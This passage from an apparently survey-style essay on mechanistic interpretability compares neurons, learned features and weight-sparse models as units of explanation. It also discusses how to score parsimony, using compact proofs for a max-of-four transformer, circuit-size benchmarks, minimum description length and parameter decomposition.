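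The neuron study used the J-lens to read a neuron's output. The J-lens translates internal activations into words by averaging their effects on the model over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and that a corrected version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The study is worth repeating with the corrected version to see whether the 1 per cent figure changes.

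### How many neurons matter at once?

An explanation also has to be small enough to follow. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, so most of its neurons were already unused for any given token.

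*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, compares how many neurons 23 open models need when each is allowed the same increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The share measures how much of the network we can ignore, but the number is what matters to someone who has to read the explanation. These counts are for predicting text in general, so the circuit for one narrow task can still be small.

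Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. Another model could use these descriptions to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, like the random circuits that almost any proposed circuit can beat. Passages on closely related topics would be harder to tell from real matches. In a more demanding simulation test, they removed a neuron and replaced it with activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, though only where the neuron was strongly active.

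Rare activations may matter more than these averages suggest. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one reason for studying networks was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a second, rare role involving tornadoes. Leaving out that role would hardly affect an average score, but we might need it to explain an unusual answer.

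Neurons already seem good enough for some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

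Researchers who use neurons don't have to choose a dictionary size, but they still have to choose which neurons to keep and which to group. Arora and colleagues explain the Dallas task using sets of neurons, while Lindsey and colleagues use sets of features. A set that represents Texas should pass the same tests whether it contains neurons or features.

### Training a model to have small circuits

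All these methods look for good units in a model trained for other purposes. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training instead, forcing most weights to be zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

This makes the units and connections easier to understand, but forcing more weights to zero makes a model of a given size less capable. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Researchers also choose the degree of sparsity, so training doesn't reveal a natural grain any more than the pruning threshold does. And we can't infer from a small circuit in a sparse model how Haiku finds the capital of Texas, because the two models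 may use different methods. Gao and colleagues had only early results on connecting sparse models to existing ones.

The units can be compared on the survey's two standards and on what decides how fine they are:

| Unit | Cost of finding it | Ease of interpretation | What sets the grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads and layers | low | often poor, because each has many roles | the model's architecture |
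| learned features | high | good, apart from the errors | dictionary size and sparsity penalty |
| neurons | low | disputed, but better than researchers thought in 2023 | the model's architecture |
| neurons in a weight-sparse model | very high, since it needs a new model | very good on simple tasks | the share of weights set to zero |

For a question like the one about Dallas, neurons are now a sensible place to start, because they take little compute and have no error nodes. Learned features are worth the extra compute and error nodes if they reveal a step that the neurons don't, and heads are still necessary for explaining attention. To compare the units fairly, researchers should use the same model, prompts and ablation for each, and test whether each explanation predicts the answers to new questions about Texas. Counting units can't replace that test, because a single feature or layer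 may take far more information to describe than a single neuron.

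## Finding the largest number: ways to score parsimony

If we understand how a network works, we should be able to check its behaviour with less effort. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks, each with one attention head and no MLP, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. A brute-force proof of a network's accuracy runs it on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) and counts the correct answers, which requires no understanding of how the network works. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that relied on an explanation of the network, and used the length of the proof to measure how much the explanation had achieved.

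### From an explanation to a proof

The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so if the input is 5, 12, 60, 58, about 92 per cent of the attention goes to 60 and nearly all the rest to 58. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since accuracy didn't fall when Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position. The direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, has little effect.

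Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a general argument that the result can't exceed the true accuracy. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by counting arithmetic operations. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to cover the worst case, as in an ablation where an opponent chooses the replacement values.

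One proof infers the network's answer to an input from its answers to simpler inputs, which is possible in a network of this type. If the network is right on every input that ends in 58 and contains only 60, 58 and 5, and on every such input with 12 in place of 5, it must also be right on 5, 12, 60, 58. The proof therefore only needs to check combinations of three numbers. Shorter proofs check only two numbers at a time and make worst-case assumptions about the rest.

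| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| two at a time, with a simplified account of attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the values we would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour in full, assuming the explanation is right about its structure. For a black box, we would need 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ (about a billion) values. Checking three numbers at a time reduces this to about 16,000.

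That proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower, which is strong evidence that the explanation gets something important right. The next proof is another 16 times shorter but guarantees only 70 per cent. The network is actually right 99.9 per cent of the time, so the missing 30 points reflect facts about the network that were unknown or had to be ignored to keep the proof short.

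We need both the length and the bound to judge an explanation, because we can do well on either one alone without understanding the network. The statement "accuracy is at least zero" requires no calculation, and brute force gives a perfect bound at enormous length. An explanation that includes the whole network is no improvement on brute force, so we can use the two scores together to detect a kind of triviality that we would miss by measuring faithfulness alone.

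A better explanation can also improve the bound without lengthening the proof. The proof that guarantees 70.2 per cent subtracts an average from one of the quantities it adds up, so it makes the worst-case assumption only about deviations from that average. Without this step, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9 per cent. The researchers could choose this step because they knew which quantities barely vary. The simplified account of attention, which treats attention as depending only on the size of each number, also gave better bounds for networks it described more accurately.

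### Proofs for larger networks

Worst-case assumptions become a serious problem when a calculation has several steps. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the product is very close to a simple pattern. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with a simple approximation before multiplying. Each replacement caused only a small error, but the proof had to allow for all the errors reinforcing one another, so the guarantee became useless.

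*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the approach to a language model with 33 million parameters, using a recipe for building proofs automatically. The recipe relies on a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that it describes many layers with one shared set of features. The possible error after each layer is

new error ≤ K × previous error + error added by this layer

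K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and every layer adds 0.1 of error, the bound on the total error grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and then 4.0 over four layers, even if the real errors mostly cancel. The resulting guarantee was informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The study therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. When only the strongest feature at each neuron was kept in one layer, a crosscoder with this penalty retained 63 per cent of its performance, against 10 per cent for an ordinary one. Explanations that treat features separately are shorter, so the penalty makes the crosscoder easier to use in a proof.

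Other formal methods face similar limits. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the model when synonyms replace the original words. They treat each layer separately because the software can't yet handle a full language model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which searches for circuits with guaranteed properties, depends on the same kind of software.

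Even so, proofs may help settle disputes between explanations, because a tighter bound at the same proof length is a better reason to prefer an explanation than plausibility. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two studies that gave incompatible but seemingly valid accounts of how a network does the same algebraic task. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, later work on networks of this kind found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

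### Counting edges

Most circuit studies use a much simpler measure of parsimony, the share of the network that the circuit contains. But this share depends on how we draw the graph. The GPT-2 name-prediction circuit, for example, makes up a far smaller share of the network when we count pairs of a head and a token position instead of heads.

For their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues measure the size of different kinds of circuits by weighted edge count. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including part of a node counts as including the same fraction of each edge. If a head has 50 outgoing edges and only one matters, a circuit made of edges can include just that one, but all 50 count towards the size of a circuit made of nodes. This makes the sizes comparable, but it favours circuits made of edges. Someone who only wants to know which heads matter may find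 a list of 26 heads simpler than a list of several hundred edges.

The benchmark's two scores are areas on a plot of faithfulness against circuit size. If f(C_k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, they are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards methods that find helpful components. The circuit–model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the model's behaviour, so lower is better. Both are areas on a plot of faithfulness against circuit size, which Mueller and colleagues estimate by joining the scores at their ten circuit sizes with straight lines.

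The table shows some of their CMD results on the name-prediction task under resample ablation. The methods in the last three rows estimate importance from gradients.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| nodes, more accurate estimate | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| edges, found with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
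| edges, more accurate estimate (EAP-IG) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The version of EAP-IG in the last row had the best results overall. It did less well on difficult science questions, where its CMD for Llama was 0.22. Circuits made of nodes scored poorly, partly because of how the benchmark counts nodes toward circuit size.

These numbers depend heavily on how the benchmark measures size. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size below 1 per cent of the edges, and 1 from there on. At the ten sizes in the benchmark, its CMD is about 0.007. If another method needs 10 per cent of the edges to do the same, its CMD is about 0.074. The second method's circuit is ten times larger, but its score is only 0.067 higher because sizes above 10 per cent make up nine-tenths of the horizontal axis. A method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model gets about 0.75,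 as random edges did for GPT-2. CMD is good for separating methods that work from methods that don't, but less good for judging whether a circuit is small enough to understand. Plotting size on a logarithmic scale would give small circuits more weight.

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the methods could recover a circuit they had trained into a small model. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random edge from the known circuit above a random edge from outside it. EAP-IG in the version above scored 0.71, while the simpler method that uses mean ablation scored 0.78, despite its worse CMD on the language models. Ablating each edge in turn and measuring the exact effect scored 0.28, worse than random edges at 0.44. They ran this method on fewer examples because it is slow, and it doesn't measure what happens when several edges are missing together. Still, a good area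 under the faithfulness curve doesn't guarantee that the edges are the right ones.

### The cost of choosing edges and understanding them

We could instead measure parsimony by the number of bits needed to specify the circuit. Suppose a network has 100 edges and a circuit contains 10 of them. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 edges out of 100, so specifying the circuit takes about 44 bits. Specifying a circuit of 50 edges takes about 96 bits. Specifying one with all 100 edges takes none, because there is only one such circuit.

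If we counted only these bits, the whole network would be the most parsimonious circuit because it is easy to specify, even though a reader would still have to understand 100 edges. A sensible score therefore has to penalize everything the circuit contains as well as the selection. It also has to penalize the circuit's errors, because otherwise the empty circuit would score best.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, does this. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives its two-part form:

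total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the explanation. L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to describe the data given the explanation, so it measures what the explanation leaves unexplained.

In an invented example, the data are a model's choices between *is* and *are* on 1,000 prompts, and describing what one edge does takes 20 bits. A circuit that agrees with the model on 98 per cent of prompts leaves 20 exceptions, which take about 141 bits to specify.

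| Edges kept | Agreement | Selection | Machinery | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 80% | 26 | 100 | 722 | 848 |
| 10 | 98% | 44 | 200 | 141 | 385 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 96 | 1,000 | 11 | 1,107 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The circuit with 10 edges now scores best by a wide margin, and the whole network scores worst. The same approach would penalise a permissive alignment map that works as a lookup table, or the variable "whatever triggers pecking" despite its perfect PROP score, because both take very many bits to describe.

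But the best-scoring explanation depends on how much behaviour we want to explain. With 100,000 prompts and the same rates of agreement, the exceptions to the 10-edge circuit take about 14,100 bits and the exceptions to the 50-edge circuit about 1,140. The totals are then about 14,400 and 2,240 bits, so the whole network has the lowest total, at 2,000. This makes sense if we need to reproduce every answer exactly, because with enough prompts any regular pattern of exceptions becomes worth including in the explanation. Someone who wants to understand the main mechanism should instead decide how much error is acceptable, then look for the shortest explanation that stays within it. Deciding how much error to accept is the same decision about grain that we make when we choose an effect to explain.

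### Description length for learned features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. We send the dictionary of features once, and then, for each token, we send a list of the active features and their strengths. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the list needs at most about

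L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

A sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Identifying the active features and recording each one's strength with 7 bits takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder because its reconstruction explains only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations.

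At the opposite extreme, we could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, so the description would be as sparse as possible. But specifying which feature it is takes about 2,000 bits, so the formula gives about 2,006 in total. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied by B instead of adding it.) Choosing by sparsity alone would therefore be a mistake, because the sparsest dictionary gives a longer description than the ordinary one.

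These figures leave out the size of the dictionary, which matters less as we send more tokens. If each number in the GPT-2 dictionary takes 8 bits, the dictionary takes about 154 million bits, and it saves that many after about 39,000 tokens. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text would never save as many bits as it takes up.

Description length also gives a reason for or against splitting features. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10 per cent of tokens, independently of each other. We could replace them with three features that never overlap: "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version is always sparser, here with 0.19 active features per token instead of 0.20. But it takes about 0.954 bits per token, compared with 0.938 for the original pair, so we should keep the pair. If A and B almost always occur together, with "both" active on 9 per cent of tokens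 and the other two on 1 per cent each, the split version takes only about 0.60 bits and is the better choice.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The shortest descriptions used features that looked like pen strokes, which several digits can share. Sparser autoencoders had features that resembled whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments. Most people would choose strokes too, which is encouraging, but it is much easier to judge whether a feature is sensible in images of digits than in a language model.

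They add that people must be able to understand each feature separately. D features form roughly D²/2 pairs, so an explanation that depends on how every pair interacts would be unusable even if it were short.

### Splitting up the weights

Sparse autoencoders describe activations, but we could also look for a short description of the weights that compute them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron account is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. Their method trains the components to meet three requirements:

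- Faithfulness: the components should add up to the network's weights. The penalty is the average squared difference.
- Minimality: a few components should be enough for any one input. The method runs the network with only the most influential ones and penalises any change in the output.
- Simplicity: each component should contain as little machinery as possible. The ideal penalty is the total rank of the weight matrices in the active components.

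The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. A rank-one matrix detects a single pattern in its input and writes a single pattern to its output. Rank is hard to minimise directly, so Braun and colleagues penalise a smoother quantity based on the strength of each direction.

Without the simplicity requirement, we could treat the whole network as one component, which would be perfectly faithful and the only component any input used. Without minimality, we could cut the weights into any rank-one pieces, even if the network needed all of them for every input. With both requirements, the method recovered the known mechanisms of three small artificial networks with only small errors.

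Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into rank-one pieces, of which about 10,000 were used overall and an average of 205 were needed for each token. Running only the pieces marked as necessary raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level it had reached after about 12 per cent of its original training. The pieces are easy to count and often easy to interpret, but they leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

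Their version guards against another trivial solution, in which each text in the training data has its own component, built to reproduce the network's output on only that text. Every text would need only one component, but the components would form a lookup table and would not explain how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude this by requiring the output to stay the same when we switch the supposedly unnecessary components on or off in any combination. A lookup table would fail this test because its thousands of unrelated entries would interfere with one another.

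There are far too many combinations of "unnecessary" pieces to test, so during training an adversary searches for the most damaging ones. The finished decomposition held up fairly well against a short search, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model after 20 steps. After 320 steps the divergence was 40.2, so some combinations severely damage the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good explanation has to survive every possible search, because an adversary can add up thousands of tiny effects that would never line up in practice. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

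Rank is an incomplete measure of simplicity, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share a rank-one matrix if the model never uses them together. The newer method therefore encourages separating them by penalizing one piece that the model needs half the time slightly more than a pair of pieces that it needs a quarter of the time each. Bushnaq and colleagues describe such penalties as stand-ins for a general measure of computational simplicity, which nobody has yet found. The number of weights used on an input is also only a rough guide to the complexity of the resulting computation.

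They also compared their pieces with transcoder features using three counts: the number active in each matrix or transcoder, the number needed to reproduce an MLP's output, and the number of weights involved. Their method lost less performance at a given size by all three measures. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods for the same objective, so it partly reflected the difference in training objectives. Reporting several counts is still good practice, because a ranking that changes with the unit depends more on the choice of unit than on the explanations.

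### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat parsimony as one of several explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science. They take accuracy, precision (making narrow predictions) and the ability to explain several observations together from Bayesian accounts. They take consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that was unavailable when the explanation was formed, from Thomas Kuhn. They also use David Deutsch's view that a good explanation is hard to vary and Carl Hempel's view that it appeals to general laws.

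They distinguish three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Dividing a transformer into four blocks of layers is very parsimonious, but describing what each block does would take a huge number of bits. A million digits of π take many bits to write out, but a short program can generate them.

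Their definition of "hard to vary" is closely related to description length. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it can increase

log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. If both terms are measured in bits, the score is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. A hard-to-vary explanation is therefore one whose total description length can't be reduced by a small change. In the invented example with 100 edges, the whole network fails this test if even one edge does nothing, because removing that edge saves 20 bits of machinery and specifying which edge is gone takes only about 7 bits.

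Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations highly for being causal, falsifiable and accurate, including under intervention. Completeness and minimality somewhat favour simplicity, but the minimality test used for the GPT-2 circuit only checks whether each head has an effect. It doesn't measure how much there is to understand. Circuits do badly on unification, because researchers usually study one behaviour at a time and get no credit for finding that two behaviours share components. Researchers also rarely appeal to general principles about which circuits a network is likely to learn.

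Description length could reward unification. Suppose the circuits for two behaviours have 10 edges each and share 6, and each edge takes 20 bits to describe. Describing the circuits separately takes 400 bits, while describing them together, with the shared edges counted once, takes 280. A researcher who explained both behaviours together would get a better score, provided the shared edges do the same thing in both circuits.

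Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs well because the method directly measures accuracy and simplicity, and because a short proof with a useful bound generally requires a causal explanation. But someone has to find that explanation before writing the proof, in this case by working out that the head attends to the largest number. They conclude that interpretability still lacks an agreed measure of simplicity, and they make finding one a priority.

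### Does simplicity depend on the language?

The length of a description in bits depends on the language we write it in. The explanation of the four-number network is short if our language has a short word for "attends to the largest number", but long if we have to define attention first. Someone could invent a language in which their favourite explanation takes a single bit.

This is a real problem, but it has limits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats every measure of complexity as a description language and notes that in any such language, at most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or less, so giving one explanation a shorter description means giving others longer ones.

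This scarcity is useful if we choose the language before we see the results. Suppose an explanation is unrelated to the network and has an even chance of predicting each yes-or-no experiment correctly. Its chance of predicting all 220 experiments correctly is 1 in 2²²⁰. There are at most 2²⁰⁰ explanations of 200 bits or less, so even if all of them were unrelated to the network, the chance that any would pass is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. This calculation fails if we choose the language afterwards, because we could then give a short name to whichever explanation happened to pass.

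We can also check how much a ranking depends on the description language. In the invented example, describing an edge took 20 bits. On 1,000 prompts, the 10-edge circuit remains the best of the five as long as an edge takes between about 2 and 81 bits. Below that range the whole network scores best, and above it the empty circuit does. Two researchers could disagree by a factor of ten about how many bits an edge takes and still choose the same circuit. If a small change in that number changed the best circuit, they would have to report that the result depended on it.

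Even a shared language may still be unsuitable for describing a network's mechanism. Edges, features and rank-one pieces each make some mechanisms easy to describe and others awkward, and a network may use a mechanism that is awkward to describe in all three. Description length is therefore most useful for comparing explanations in the same units. To compare explanations in different units, researchers should also count the length of the units' definitions, such as the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder.

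### The real mechanism may be complicated

Training rewards a network only for good predictions, so its mechanism may not be simple. A preference for short explanations could lead us to a neat explanation that leaves out much of what the network does. The short proofs about the four-number networks show this on a small scale. Treating attention as if it depended only on the size of each number is nearly right, but the networks also have other attention patterns, and ignoring them weakens the bound.

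The objection is strong against a fixed limit on a circuit's size. If the mechanism needs 50 edges, a limit of 10 guarantees a wrong answer. The objection is weaker against a two-part score, which allows extra detail whenever it saves more bits than it adds. In the example with 100,000 prompts, the most complicated option available had the best score. So we can use description length without assuming that networks are simple, as long as we accept that extra detail should shorten the total description.

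Some detail may never do so. Networks can contain many small effects that nearly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these effects don't build up from layer to layer. Bushnaq and colleagues face the same question about the small amount of noise that circuits add when they are inactive on an input. They accept that a description without this noise is not completely faithful, but argue that the loss is usually worth it because the description is much shorter and still predicts nearly everything we care about. Leaving out the noise is reasonable when the goal is to understand typical behaviour, but risky when the goal is to rule out a rare failure, which might depend on exactly those small effects.

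When a short proof gives a weak bound, it can be hard to tell whether the network is complicated or we have missed a simpler explanation. Gross and colleagues found that the parts of their proofs they couldn't shorten seemed to match the parts of the network they didn't understand, such as exactly how the head copies a number to the output. If someone later finds an explanation that tightens the bound without lengthening the proof, as happened with the algebraic networks, at least some of the apparent complexity came from the earlier explanation. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the network has no simpler explanation.
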